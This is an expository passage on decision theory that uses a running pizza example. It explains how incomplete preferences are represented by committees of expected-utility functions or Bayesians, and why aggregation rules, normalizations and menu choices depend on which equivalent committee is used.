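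If finitely many Bayesians represent a preference, and all of them rank plain lowest and both toppings highest, the minimal committee is still unique apart from rescaling and state-by-state constants. Every function in the committee's cone gives each pizza a value between those of plain and both toppings in each state. If the function's negative were also in the cone, the function would have to give all the pizzas the same value in each state, so the cone contains no opposed pair. The earlier uniqueness result therefore applies, with state-and-pizza combinations in place of outcomes. The minimal committee's members are Bayesians because every finite committee that represents the preference, including the original one, must contain copies of them.

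### Which preferences have a committee of Bayesians

If an agent can rank all acts, the axioms and Anscombe and Aumann's condition guarantee that a single Bayesian represents the agent's preferences. The condition is weaker when preferences are incomplete, because it extends only the rankings the agent already has. Nau proves that in this case the condition guarantees only that at least one Bayesian agrees with all the agent's preferences. Representing the whole preference may also require committee members whose tastes depend on the state.

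His example has three states, which can be rain, cloud and sun. A voucher gives a plain pizza if it rains, a mushroom pizza if it is cloudy and both toppings if it is sunny. The agent considers each kind of weather at least 10 per cent likely, and ranks the voucher at least as high as an even chance of plain or both toppings. It also makes two comparisons that combine the voucher with other acts. For a Bayesian who gives the voucher the value V and mushroom the utility m, these comparisons amount to

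V ≥ 0.5 + p(rain) · (0.9 − m) and V ≥ 0.5 + p(cloud) · (m − 0.1).

Since m cannot be both at least 0.9 and at most 0.1, one of the two right-hand sides must exceed 0.5. Nau calculates that V is at least 0.564 for every Bayesian who agrees with the comparisons. V reaches this minimum when rain, cloud and sun have probabilities of 0.41, 0.1 and 0.49, and m is about 0.743.

A member whose taste depends on the weather can have a lower value for V. With the same probabilities, let mushroom be worth 0.9 in the rain and 0.1 when it is cloudy. Both right-hand sides then equal 0.5, and so does the value of the voucher, since 0.1 · 0.1 + 0.49 = 0.5. Anscombe and Aumann's condition does not exclude this member. The agent can therefore find the voucher incomparable to a 54 per cent chance of both toppings, with plain otherwise. If it does, no committee of Bayesians represents it, because every Bayesian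 who agrees with its stated comparisons prefers the voucher.

Nau's remedy is a stronger axiom. Suppose the agent ranks f at least as high as g, and still does when we mix one lottery into f and another into g in a single state. The axiom then requires the ranking to hold when we mix in the same two lotteries in a different state, provided their weight is small enough to allow for the difference between the states' probabilities. In the example, applying the axiom once raises the lowest possible value of the voucher from 0.5 to 0.54, and applying it repeatedly brings that value towards 0.564.

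Nau replaces the usual axiom with the stronger one and proves that a preference satisfies his axioms exactly when a committee of Bayesians represents it. To construct the committee from a finite list of comparisons, we find all the Bayesians who agree with the list. Their weighted averages form a convex set that represents the same preference, but many members of that set are not Bayesians.

There is some disagreement about whether rationality requires the stronger axiom. Nau reports Seidenfeld's suggestion that an agent should prefer f to g whenever the opposite preference would conflict with the axioms. In the example, the agent cannot consistently rank the 54 per cent chance above the voucher, so choosing the chance may seem irrational. Nau replies that an agent with incomplete preferences can choose an option without preferring it. The suggestion is then an additional axiom, which an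 agent might reasonably reject.

An easier condition also works when there are finitely many states and outcomes. Take four acts f, g, h and j, and a fixed proportion for mixing them. For each state s, let h(s) and j(s) be the lotteries that h and j give in s, and consider receiving each of these lotteries in every state. If mixing f with h(s) is at least as good as mixing g with j(s) for every s, then mixing f with h must be at least as good as mixing g with j. Every Bayesian satisfies this condition, because we can multiply each state's expected-utility inequality by that state's probability and add the results. This condition, independence, continuity and the existence of a best and a worst outcome all hold exactly when the agent has a committee of Bayesians.

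An agent whose only member is A + B violates the condition even without f and g. It gives a value of 1 to a pepperoni pizza whatever the weather, and also to a mushroom pizza whatever the weather. The condition then requires a voucher for mushroom in the rain and pepperoni in dry weather to be as good as a pepperoni pizza whatever the weather, but A + B gives the voucher a value of only 0.2.

Seidenfeld and colleagues work with strict preferences, which leads to a different problem. Suppose that plain is worth 0 and both toppings 1 to two Bayesians. One gives rain a probability of 0.1 and mushroom a utility of 0.1, while the other gives them 0.3 and 0.4. Start with the strict preferences that they share, and add that the agent strictly prefers

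- a mushroom pizza to a 10 per cent chance of both toppings (with plain otherwise), and
- a 40 per cent chance of both toppings to a mushroom pizza.

The first preference rules out one Bayesian, who is indifferent between the two options, and the second rules out the other. By their theorem about two Bayesians, no Bayesian is left, but their axioms, including a version of Anscombe and Aumann's condition, still hold.

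Weighted averages of the two original Bayesians agree with all the agent's preferences, and some of them are nearly Bayesian. With a weight of 99 per cent on the first Bayesian and 1 per cent on the second, mushroom is worth about 0.109 in the rain and 0.102 in dry weather. The main theorem of Seidenfeld and colleagues guarantees approximations of this kind. For any finite list of prizes and any positive margin, some agreeing member has utilities that vary by no more than the margin across a set of states, and the probability that the true state lies outside this set is no greater than the margin.

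In Nau's theory, which uses weak preferences and includes their limits, the agent can exclude a Bayesian only by a positive margin. For example, if it ranks a mushroom pizza at least as high as an 11 per cent chance of both toppings, repeated use of Anscombe and Aumann's condition leaves only the second Bayesian. A margin on the other comparison leaves only the first, and margins on both lead to a contradiction. So the gap between Bayesians and near-Bayesians in this example exists only if the agent can exclude the boundary without moving it.

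*Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013) gives two sets of axioms that yield a committee of Bayesians whose beliefs and tastes can both vary. It also derives two special cases, one with a single taste and many beliefs and one with a single belief and many tastes. The abstract of an earlier version, *Objective and Subjective Expected Utility with Incomplete Preferences*, describes the results as resolving long-standing open questions. Such a committee can still contain redundant Bayesians, and we can still offset a change in probabilities with a change in stakes unless we adopt the convention.

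### One taste and many beliefs

Truman Bewley studied agents who can rank all lotteries with known probabilities but may be unsure how likely the states are. The members of the committee that represents such an agent share one utility function u and differ only in their beliefs. If C is the set of these beliefs, the agent weakly prefers act f to act g, written f ≿ g, exactly when the expected utility of f is at least as high as that of g under every belief p in C.

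For example, suppose an agent assigns a utility of 0 to a plain pizza, 0.3 to mushroom, 0.6 to pepperoni and 1 to both toppings, and its probabilities for rain range from 0.4 to 0.7. A voucher for both toppings if it rains, and plain otherwise, has a value between 0.4 and 0.7. The agent prefers the voucher to a mushroom pizza and finds it incomparable to a pepperoni pizza, but prefers an 80 per cent chance of both toppings to the voucher.

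A weighted average of two members with the same taste has that taste and the weighted average of their beliefs, so we can include all such averages and require C to be convex. Cerreia-Vioglio (2016), in *Objective rationality and uncertainty averse preferences*, states a theorem that the closed convex set C is unique and u is unique up to positive affine rescaling. The theorem assumes arbitrarily good and bad outcomes, but with finitely many states a best and a worst outcome are enough to determine C.

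Suppose a belief q lies outside C. As in the proof for lotteries, we can find numbers x(s), one for each state, whose average is lower under q than under every belief in C, and we can rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. Let f be the act that, in each state s, gives both toppings with probability x(s) and plain otherwise. If m is the lowest average under any belief in C, the agent ranks f at least as high as getting both toppings with probability m and plain otherwise, whatever the weather. A member with belief q ranks f lower, so adding q would change the preference.

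Although C is unique, the committee need not be. Two members with rain probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7 represent the same preference as the whole interval, since every other probability in it is a weighted average of those two. With three states, C could be a disc, which no finite committee could represent. These ambiguities concern choices between two acts, but Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, find that choices from larger menus can distinguish any two sets of probabilities.

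The result also requires C to be closed. Seidenfeld and colleagues compare an agent whose probabilities for an event are all greater than 0.6 with one whose probabilities are all at least 0.6. Only the first agent strictly prefers a bet on the event to a 60 per cent chance of the same prize. The two agents have the same weak preferences if those preferences include their limits.

C is unique only if the stakes are equal in rain and dry weather. If pizza mattered twice as much in dry weather, the same choices would imply twice the odds of rain. The agent's probabilities of rain would then range from about 0.57 to 0.82 instead of 0.4 to 0.7, but its preferences between acts would not change.

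## Decisions that depend on which equivalent committee is used

When an agent has to choose between options that its preference leaves unranked, two committees that represent the same preference can lead to different choices. This can happen when the choice is made by adding up the members' utilities, taking a vote, or picking the option whose lowest utility across members is highest. These rules depend on the scale of the utilities or the number of members, but the preference fixes only the committee's cone.

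### Four rules on one menu

Suppose the pizza agent must choose from pepperoni, mushroom and all the lotteries between them. Let t be the probability of pepperoni and 1 − t the probability of mushroom. Expected utility is then t under u₁ and 1 − t under u₂. Raising t increases the first and decreases the second, so no two options on this menu are comparable, and the preference excludes none of them.

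Adding utilities is the simplest rule. With {u₁, u₂}, the sum is t + (1 − t) = 1 for every t, so all the options tie. With the equivalent committee {u₁, 3u₂}, it is

t + 3(1 − t) = 3 − 2t,

which is highest at t = 0, so the rule picks mushroom. With {3u₁, u₂}, it picks pepperoni.

Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the result of a majority vote, but changing the committee's members can. Under {u₁, u₂}, every vote between two options is a tie. If we add the redundant member 2u₁ + u₂, whose expected utility is 2t + (1 − t) = 1 + t, pepperoni beats every other option by two votes to one. If we add u₁ + 2u₂ instead, its expected utility is 2 − t, and mushroom wins by the same margin. Any added member a·u₁ + b·u₂ with positive weights decides every vote, because it sides with u₁ and u₂ when they agree and its preference determines the result when they disagree.

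We could also choose the option whose lowest expected utility in the committee is highest. For {u₁, u₂}, the lower of t and 1 − t is highest at t = 1/2. For {u₁, 3u₂}, the two utilities are equal when t = 3(1 − t), so the rule gives t = 3/4. Adding a constant can also change the choice. For {u₁ + 1, u₂}, u₂ is never greater than u₁ + 1, so the rule maximizes u₂ and picks mushroom.

The last rule comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. It multiplies the members' gains over a fallback, which is what they get if they reach no agreement. With plain pizza as the fallback, the product for {u₁, u₂} is t(1 − t), which is highest at t = 1/2. Multiplying u₂ by 3 triples the product for every option and changes nothing. Adding 2u₁ + u₂ gives

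t(1 − t)(1 + t) = t − t³,

whose slope, 1 − 3t², is zero at t = 1/√3, or about 0.577.

The table below shows the value of t that each rule selects. "Ignored" means that a change of this kind never affects the rule's choice. A set cannot contain the same function twice, so to count u₁ twice we can add u₁ + 1.

| Rule | {u₁, u₂} | Multiply u₂ by 3 | Add 1 to u₁ | Count u₁ twice | Add 2u₁ + u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
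| Sum | any t | 0 | ignored | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | any t | ignored | ignored | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-off member | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 | ignored | 1/2 |
| Product of gains | 1/2 | ignored | ignored | 2/3 | 0.577 |

The worst-off rule gives the same answer after the last change only because the new member's utilities are large enough. If we add 0.2 · (2u₁ + u₂) instead, the new member is the worst off at t = 1/2, with an expected utility of 0.3. The best choice is then t = 2/3, where the new member and u₂ both have an expected utility of 1/3.

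Anyone who can choose among equivalent committees can get almost any result. The worst-off rule applied to {a·u₁, b·u₂} gives t = b/(a + b). If we count u₁ m times and u₂ n times, the product rule gives t = m/(m + n). Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, connects this kind of replication with versions of Nash's rule that treat the two sides unequally. The product rule also needs a fallback, which the preference does not provide. If the fallback is a 20 per cent chance of pepperoni and plain otherwise, the product for {u₁, u₂} is (t − 0.2)(1 − t), and the rule gives t = 0.6.

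### The complete rankings that a preference permits

Although these rules can select different options, equivalent committees agree on which complete rankings are compatible with the preference. This follows from a theorem in welfare economics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, begins by acknowledging that the old idea of social welfare as a plain sum of utilities had not survived criticism. His theorem gives weighted sums a different justification. Suppose that each person in a group has a complete expected-utility preference, and so does the group as a whole. If the group ranks p at least as high as q whenever every person does, then its utility function w has the form

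w = θ₁u₁ + … + θₖuₖ + γ,

where no weight θᵢ is negative and γ is any constant.

If we treat the people as committee members, this means that w lies in the committee's cone. A completion of the agent's preference is a ranking represented by such a w. The condition on w depends only on the committee's unanimous judgements, which are the same for all equivalent committees. So equivalent committees permit the same completions, namely those represented by utility functions in the largest committee.

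For the pizza agent, these functions have the form a·u₁ + b·u₂ + c, with a and b non-negative, or positive if the completion must also respect strict preferences. On our menu, a completion favours pepperoni if a > b and mushroom if b > a, and it is indifferent among all the options if a = b. The preference does not determine which of these completions to use.

The weights that produce a given completion depend on the committee. For w = 2u₁ + u₂, the weights are 2 and 1 with {u₁, u₂}, 2 and 1/3 with {u₁, 3u₂}, and 1 and 1 with {2u₁, u₂}. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, calls Harsanyi's weights "almost arbitrary" unless the individual utility functions are fixed. So a weight of 2 is not evidence that one member matters twice as much as another.

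This is also a problem when the members are real people. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, explains that a plain sum represents the overall ranking only if we choose each person's utility function suitably. Each function comes from a separate ranking, which gives no standard for comparing one person's gain with another's. She accepts that Harsanyi therefore established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. She defends him against a different objection, from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, that utilities derived from choices between lotteries need not measure well-being.

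The worst-off and product rules respect unanimous judgements but violate independence, so neither selects an expected-utility completion. With {u₁, u₂}, both rank an even chance of pepperoni or mushroom strictly above either pizza for sure. No expected-utility ranking can do this, because it places the value of a mixture between the values of its parts.

Both rules can even choose an option that no completion ranks highest. Suppose the menu has three options: pepperoni for sure, mushroom for sure, and a 40 per cent chance of both toppings, with plain otherwise. The last option gives each member 0.4, so both rules choose it when the set is {u₁, u₂}. A completion with weights a and b gives it 0.4(a + b), but gives the better of the two sure pizzas at least 0.5(a + b). So unless both weights are zero, the completion ranks one of the sure pizzas higher.

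### Members with incomplete preferences of their own

Harsanyi assumed that each person could rank everything. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop this assumption, both because people may be undecided and because an observer may know only part of what they prefer. Each person i now has a committee Uᵢ, which includes the weighted averages of its members. If the group respects every unanimous judgement, each of its utility functions is still a weighted sum, with one function uᵢ taken from each person's committee:

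w = θ₁u₁ + … + θₖuₖ + γ, with each uᵢ in Uᵢ.

The theorem requires a technical condition on limits, which always holds when each person's preference has a finite committee.

Besides the weights, we now have to choose which utility function represents each person. Suppose Ann has the single utility function u₁, while Ben has the committee {u₂, 2u₁ + u₂}, together with its averages. Ben cannot compare pepperoni and mushroom. If the group's utility function is w = 2u₁ + u₂, we can describe it in several ways:

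- Ann has weight 2, and Ben has weight 1 with the function u₂.
- Ann has weight 1, and Ben has weight 1 with the average function u₁ + u₂.
- Ann has weight 0, and Ben has weight 1 with the function 2u₁ + u₂.

All three describe the same ranking, even though both people's committees and their scales stay fixed. Danan and colleagues point out that this makes non-uniqueness more severe here than in Harsanyi's original theorem.

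But the set of permitted group rankings does not depend on these descriptions. Ann and Ben agree on a comparison exactly when all members of {u₁, u₂, 2u₁ + u₂} do. This pooled committee is equivalent to {u₁, u₂}, so the permitted completions are the same as before. In the working-paper version, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) use a similar idea in a second proof for finite committees. They treat each extreme point of a person's committee as an artificial person with complete preferences and apply Harsanyi's theorem to this larger group.

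When a committee is infinite, the group's utility function may be a limit of weighted sums without being a weighted sum itself. Danan and colleagues give an example with four outcomes and two people, one with a single utility function and the other with a disc of them. In this example, one group ranking respects every unanimous judgement, but no weighted sum represents it. The cone of a committee still contains the group's utility function, because the cone includes limits.

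### Normalizing the utilities

A natural fix is to put all the members on a common scale before adding their utilities. For example, we could divide each function by its range, the difference between its highest and lowest values. We could also divide by the standard deviation, which gives every function the same variance, or by the distance from the mean to the maximum or from the minimum to the mean. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare several such methods for people's utilities and for rival moral theories.

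With equal weight on each of the four pizzas, all these methods treat u₁ and u₂ alike. But suppose the shop's full list has ten pizzas, five with pepperoni and one with mushroom. The table shows the result of dividing each function by its spread over this list. The last column applies the worst-off rule to these normalized functions, which still assign 0 to pizzas that lack the member's topping.

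| Measure of spread | u₁ | u₂ | Normalized sum | Choice by sum | Worst-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | u₁ + u₂ | any t | t = 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2u₁ + 3.33u₂ | mushroom | t = 0.625 |
| Mean to maximum | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2u₁ + 1.11u₂ | pepperoni | t ≈ 0.357 |
| Minimum to mean | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2u₁ + 10u₂ | mushroom | t ≈ 0.833 |

MacAskill and colleagues use a principle of "equal say" to choose a method. With finitely many options, we can treat a utility function as a point in space and measure its influence by its distance from the nearest constant function, which would have no effect on the decision. Ordinary straight-line distance leads to the standard deviation. Other notions of distance lead to the range or to the average distance from the median, so the principle narrows the set of methods but doesn't single one out. They reject the range because it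 gives too much influence to a function that places almost every option at one of its two extremes. They tentatively favour equalizing the variance.

The online essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* expresses less confidence that any method is best. It points out that only the range stays the same when an option is listed more than once. If the shop lists its mushroom pizza under five names, the mean and variance of u₂ change, although the agent has nothing new to choose from.

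Normalizing separately for each menu avoids the need for the full list, but it makes choices inconsistent. Suppose we offer pepperoni, mushroom, and an even chance of pepperoni or plain in pairs, and divide each member's utility by its range on that pair. Pepperoni ties with mushroom, and mushroom ties with the even chance, because in each of these pairs the members favour different options and normalizing makes both members' utility differences 1. But pepperoni beats the even chance. MacAskill and colleagues show that every method that normalizes menu by menu can even produce a cycle, recommending A over B, B over C and C over A.

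Normalization also doesn't determine which members are on the committee. Over the original four pizzas, 2u₁ + u₂ has a range of 3. If we add it to {u₁, u₂} and normalize by range, the sum becomes (5/3)u₁ + (4/3)u₂, which favours pepperoni. So this repair requires a list of options with weights, a measure of spread and a reason to give each listed member equal influence, none of which comes from the preference.

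### Using only the extreme members

Keeping only one member from each extreme direction removes all copies and compromises. For the pizza agent, this leaves only u₁ and u₂, up to rescaling. A majority vote on our menu is then always a tie, and the product rule gives t = 1/2 with plain as the fallback. The sum and worst-off rules still depend on scale, because {u₁, 3u₂} also has one member from each extreme direction.

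This repair assumes that each extreme direction deserves the same influence, but a very small change in the preference can change the number of extreme directions. Suppose we add a third member that gives 0 to plain and pepperoni, 1 to mushroom and 1.01 to both toppings. It lies just outside the cone of {u₁, u₂}, so the new committee has three extreme members. The rankings of the four pizzas stay the same, but the agent now slightly prefers an even chance of plain or both toppings to an even chance of pepperoni or mushroom. On our menu, the new member agrees with u₂. Mushroom therefore wins the vote by two to one, and the product becomes t(1 − t)², which is highest at t = 1/3. Replacing 1.01 with 1.0001 would give the same result.

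The extreme members can also change when an outcome is added. With prizes of 0, 1, 2 and 3 dollars, first-order stochastic dominance has three extreme members, the thresholds for reaching 1, 2 and 3 dollars. If each is scaled to run from 0 to 1, their sum equals the number of dollars, so an even chance of 1 or 3 dollars ties with 2 dollars for sure. Adding a prize of 2.50 dollars adds a threshold, and the sum becomes 2 for a prize of 2 dollars and 4 for a prize of 3 dollars. The even chance then beats the sure 2 dollars, by 2.5 to 2, although neither option can pay 2.50 dollars. If the added prize were 1.50 dollars instead, the sure 2 dollars would win by 3 to 2.5.

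If the cone contains an opposed pair, this repair may not give a unique list of voters. If the extreme members form a circle, we would need to decide how to weight its parts before we could add utilities or count votes.

### Applying a rule to the whole cone

The largest committee is unique, so a rule that uses all its members cannot depend on an arbitrary choice of members. But this committee contains infinitely many functions, including every rescaled copy of each. Their sum has no finite value, and a vote requires a measure of the share of functions that favour each option.

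A uniform measure depends on how the utility functions are scaled, so it is less neutral than it may look. If we spread votes evenly over the averages a·u₁ + (1 − a)·u₂, for a between 0 and 1, pepperoni wins the votes with a > 1/2, which are half of the total. If we instead spread them evenly over a·u₁ + (1 − a)·3u₂, pepperoni wins only when a > 3(1 − a), or a > 3/4. Its share falls to a quarter, although the two families contain the same functions apart from rescaling.

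Danan proves a more general limit on rules that turn sets of utility functions into complete rankings. If such a rule respects unanimous indifference and independence, and ranks any two options p and q using only the utilities the functions assign to them, it must be indifferent between all options. In outline, independence means that only the differences in utility between p and q matter. If these range from −1 to 1, swapping p and q leaves the range unchanged, so the rule must be indifferent between them. Danan shows that this indifference extends to every pair whose differences fall within that range, even if they run from 0.5 to 1 and every function therefore gives p the higher utility. Since any bounded range fits inside a symmetric one, the same argument applies to every pair.

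One response is to accept an incomplete ranking. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2013) find in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities* that utilitarian rules leave the least indeterminacy in the group's utility function, but do not always remove it. Another response is to give up independence and judge options by their worst case. Danan also describes a two-stage procedure that follows unanimous judgements where they exist and uses the worst case elsewhere.

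For the pizza agent, we can define the worst-off rule on the whole cone without choosing a measure. We normalize every non-constant function so that plain has value 0 and both toppings has value 1. The normalized functions are the weighted averages of u₁ and u₂, and an average is never below the lower of the two. The rule therefore gives t = 1/2 for every equivalent committee normalized this way.

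But the agent's preference does not require these two reference points. We could keep plain at 0 and give the value 1 to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of pepperoni and a 25 per cent chance of mushroom. Both u₁ and u₂ rank this lottery strictly above plain, so the new scale is just as consistent with the preference. It turns u₁ into (4/3)u₁ and u₂ into 4u₂, and the worst-off rule now gives t = 3/4. In general, if the reference lottery has a chance r of pepperoni and 1 − r of mushroom, the two normalized utilities are t/r and (1 − t)/(1 − r). They are equal at t = r, so the rule always selects the lottery we used to set the scale.

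## Evidence that narrows down the members

Rankings of pairs of lotteries determine a committee's cone but not its members. Choices from larger menus can reveal more, as can the joint preferences of some members or the way a group's purchases respond to prices. All of this evidence depends on assumptions about how the agent or group chooses.

### Choices from menus of three or more

Suppose the pizza agent can choose a pepperoni pizza, a mushroom pizza, or X, a lottery that gives both toppings with probability 0.6 and a plain pizza otherwise. The agent cannot compare any two of these, so its preference excludes none of them. But if it takes an option only if at least one committee member ranks it first, alone or tied, its choices depend on which of the equivalent committees it has.

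| Option | u₁ | u₂ | ½u₁ + ½u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| pepperoni | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| mushroom | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| X | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With {u₁, u₂}, the agent may take pepperoni or mushroom but never X. If we add the redundant member ½u₁ + ½u₂, the agent may also take X. Choices from two-option menus cannot show whether this member is in the set, because whenever the average ranks p at least as high as q, at least one of u₁ and u₂ does too.

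The philosopher Isaac Levi calls an option E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under some probability and utility function that the agent has not ruled out. He requires the set of probabilities and the set of utility functions to be convex. A convex set that contains u₁ and u₂ also contains their average, so under Levi's version of the rule the agent may always take X. We can use the menu to test for the average only if we drop convexity, as Seidenfeld and colleagues do.

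They defend this with a medical example. Two experts agree that whether a patient has an allergy is independent of whether it will be sunny, but one gives the allergy a probability of 0.4 and sun 0.2, while the other gives them 0.6 and 0.8. One treatment is worth 1 if the patient has no allergy and 0 otherwise, and a second treatment is worth the reverse. A third plan uses the second treatment if it is sunny and the first if it is not, but loses 0.01 in value either way. Each expert values one treatment at 0.6 and the weather plan at 0.55, so neither ranks the plan first. But averaging their probability distributions makes allergy and sun correlated, and under that average both treatments are worth 0.5 while the weather plan is worth 0.55. If the set had to be convex, it would include this average, and it would be acceptable to give up 0.01 to let the weather decide the treatment.

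The menu with X does not detect every redundant member. Under a·u₁ + (1 − a)·u₂, pepperoni is worth a, mushroom 1 − a and X 0.6, so X comes first only if a is between 0.4 and 0.6. To test for 0.7u₁ + 0.3u₂, we can offer three other options:

- a 30 per cent chance of both toppings, with plain otherwise
- a 3/7 chance of pepperoni, with plain otherwise
- a mushroom pizza for sure

The chance of pepperoni, the mushroom pizza and the chance of both toppings are all worth 0.3 under 0.7u₁ + 0.3u₂. If the weight on u₁ is above 0.7, the chance of pepperoni is worth more than 0.3, and if it is below 0.7, the mushroom pizza is. The chance of both toppings is still worth 0.3 in either case, so the agent may take it only if the committee contains a rescaled copy of 0.7u₁ + 0.3u₂.

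Seidenfeld and colleagues use this construction for beliefs, with a fixed utility function. For any probability distribution over n states, they build a menu of at most n + 1 options that all have the same expected utility under that distribution. The agent may take every option on this menu exactly when the agent's set contains the distribution. If two sets of distributions differ, some distribution belongs to only one of them, so the two sets allow different choices from its menu. This holds even if the sets have the same convex hull, meaning the same weighted averages of their members.

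A similar menu can test for any non-constant utility function u over finitely many outcomes. The menu contains a lottery p that gives every outcome a positive probability, a set of surrounding lotteries that u ranks equal to p, and one lottery that u ranks lower. The surrounding lotteries cover every direction in which u stays constant, and their average is p. A member can rank p first only if it ranks the surrounding lotteries equal to p, which makes it either a rescaled copy of u or a constant. We must exclude constants because, under this rule, a single constant member would make every option acceptable.

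These tests require us to know every option the agent would be willing to take. If the agent follows the rule and takes X once, its committee has a member whose *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent takes pepperoni a hundred times, its committee may still have such a member, because the rule does not say how the agent chooses among acceptable options. Each precise menu tests for only one function, so no finite number of them can check every function in the cone.

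We also need evidence that the agent follows this rule. The table compares it with two other rules, on the menu with X and on a menu where the chance of both toppings is only 40 per cent.

| The agent takes | Committee | Lottery with 40% | Lottery with 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| any member's first choice | {u₁, u₂} | never | never |
| any member's first choice | {u₁, u₂, ½u₁ + ½u₂} | never | sometimes |
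| anything no other option beats | either | sometimes | sometimes |
| the option best for the worst-off member | either | always | always |

If an agent is willing to choose any option that no other option beats, its choices reveal nothing about the committee's members beyond the cone. Whether one option beats another depends only on the preference, so committees that represent the same preference allow the same choices from every menu, however large.

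A coin toss can show which rule an agent follows. Suppose we add an even chance of pepperoni or mushroom to the menu with the 40 per cent lottery. This gives each topping a 50 per cent chance, so it beats the lottery. An agent that takes any unbeaten option would be willing to take the lottery before this addition but not after. An agent that takes only members' first choices would refuse the lottery both times, because no member can value a mixture of pepperoni and mushroom above the better of the two. Seidenfeld and colleagues turn the second agent's consistency into an axiom: an agent that rejects an option when mixtures of the others are available must also reject it when those mixtures are unavailable.

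### Members as patterns of choice

Taking any member's first choice can conflict with the agent's preference. For example, u₁ assigns the same utility to pepperoni alone and to both toppings, but the agent strictly prefers both toppings. Evren's stricter unanimity rule avoids this conflict by requiring every member to give the preferred lottery a strictly higher expected utility.

His main assumption, open-continuity, is that if the agent strictly prefers lottery p to lottery q, it still does after any small enough change to either lottery. The original pizza agent violates this. It prefers pepperoni to plain but cannot compare pepperoni with a lottery that gives mushroom with probability 0.01 and plain otherwise. The same is true for any smaller positive probability of mushroom.

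Evren considers an agent who has at least one strict preference and never prefers a lottery to itself. He proves that if the agent's strict preference is transitive and satisfies independence and open-continuity, it has a compact committee under the stricter rule. The committee's members are all Aumann utilities, so the agent never strictly prefers another option on the menu to a member's first choice. Evren therefore regards each member as a possible "self" of the agent.

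For example, suppose the stricter rule applies to the committee {2u₁ + u₂, u₁ + 2u₂}, and the menu contains pepperoni, mushroom, X and all their mixtures. Apart from rescaling, the weighted averages of the committee's members are the functions a·u₁ + (1 − a)·u₂ with a between 1/3 and 2/3. Evren proves that on a menu containing all mixtures of its options, no option beats p if and only if some weighted average of members, or a limit of such averages, ranks p first. Pepperoni ranks first when a is between 0.6 and 2/3, X when a is between 0.4 and 0.6, and mushroom when a is between 1/3 and 0.4. Each function therefore describes a pattern of choice the agent might follow, and any two that are not rescaled copies of each other lead to different choices on some menu.

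Evren contrasts this agent with one that follows the ordinary unanimity rule. He compares the second agent to a coalition of individuals who respect the Pareto principle. The coalition prefers p to q when nobody loses and somebody gains. A single member may be unable to choose on the coalition's behalf. For example, the member with utility u₁ is indifferent between pepperoni and both toppings.

The coalition's choices can also change abruptly. Suppose the menu contains a pepperoni pizza and a lottery that gives mushroom with probability 1/n and both toppings otherwise. The coalition {u₁, u₂} may take pepperoni for every n, since the lottery is slightly worse than pepperoni according to u₁. But in the limit as n grows, the lottery gives both toppings for sure, and the coalition must refuse pepperoni. Evren shows that open-continuity rules out such changes.

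We cannot tell from the correspondence between members and patterns of choice whether a utility set includes a redundant average. On Evren's scale, which assigns 1 to one chosen lottery and 0 to a worse one, two utility sets represent the same strict preference exactly when they have the same closed convex hull, that is, the same weighted averages and limits of those averages. The average of the two members in the example describes a pattern of choice that the agent might follow, whether or not we list it as a member.

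Evren also considers menus that do not contain mixtures. In his example, Klaus must book a restaurant for a guest without knowing whether she prefers meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specialises in meat, another in vegetarian dishes, and a third offers both at lower quality. If that quality is low enough, tossing a coin between the first two restaurants is better for Klaus than booking the third, although neither of them is better than the third on its own.

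Yuval Heller has proposed that a rational agent should avoid any option that such a random choice would beat. Evren's results imply that if the committee includes all averages of its members and their limits, Heller's rule allows the same options as taking any member's first choice. Heller's rule depends only on the agent's strict preference, so an agent with such a committee reveals nothing new by choosing from larger menus. The menu with X could distinguish equivalent committees only because {u₁, u₂} leaves out the average.

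Open-continuity is hard to test because the ordinary and stricter rules disagree only when at least one member is indifferent. With the committee {2u₁ + u₂, u₁ + 2u₂}, for instance, only the ordinary rule ranks a sure mushroom pizza above a 50 per cent chance of pepperoni with plain otherwise. At a 49 per cent chance, both rules rank the mushroom pizza higher.

### Joint preferences of pairs

When the members are people, we may also be able to observe what some of them would choose together. In the 2008 version of *Multiperson Utility*, Shapley and Baucells show that these joint preferences can identify the relative weights of the members' utilities, which the group's unanimous rankings do not determine.

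They assume that each individual has a complete preference, but a coalition's preference may be incomplete. The Extended Pareto Rule links individual and coalition preferences. Under this rule, if two coalitions with no members in common both rank p at least as high as q, then so does their combined coalition, and its preference is strict if either of theirs is.

Suppose Ann cares only about pepperoni, Ben only about mushroom and Cara only about olives, with utility functions u₁, u₂ and u₃. Ann and Ben have a complete joint preference over lotteries, and they are indifferent between a mushroom pizza and a lottery that gives a pepperoni pizza with a 50 per cent chance and a plain one otherwise. Their joint utility is therefore 2u₁ + u₂. Ben and Cara also have a complete joint preference, and they are indifferent between a mushroom pizza and a lottery that gives an olive pizza with a one-in-three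 chance and a plain one otherwise, so their joint utility is u₂ + 3u₃.

By the Extended Pareto Rule, the utility of all three must be a weighted sum of Ann and Ben's joint utility and Cara's own. Ann's weight is therefore twice Ben's. The utility must also be a weighted sum of Ann's own utility and Ben and Cara's joint one, so Cara's weight is three times Ben's. Apart from rescaling, the only solution is

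2u₁ + u₂ + 3u₃.

If Ann and Cara also have a complete joint preference, their joint utility must be 2u₁ + 3u₃. Any other ratio would contradict the two we already have, just as inconsistent exchange rates between three currencies would let a trader profit by exchanging money in a circle. Shapley and Baucells call this consistency requirement "no arbitrage".

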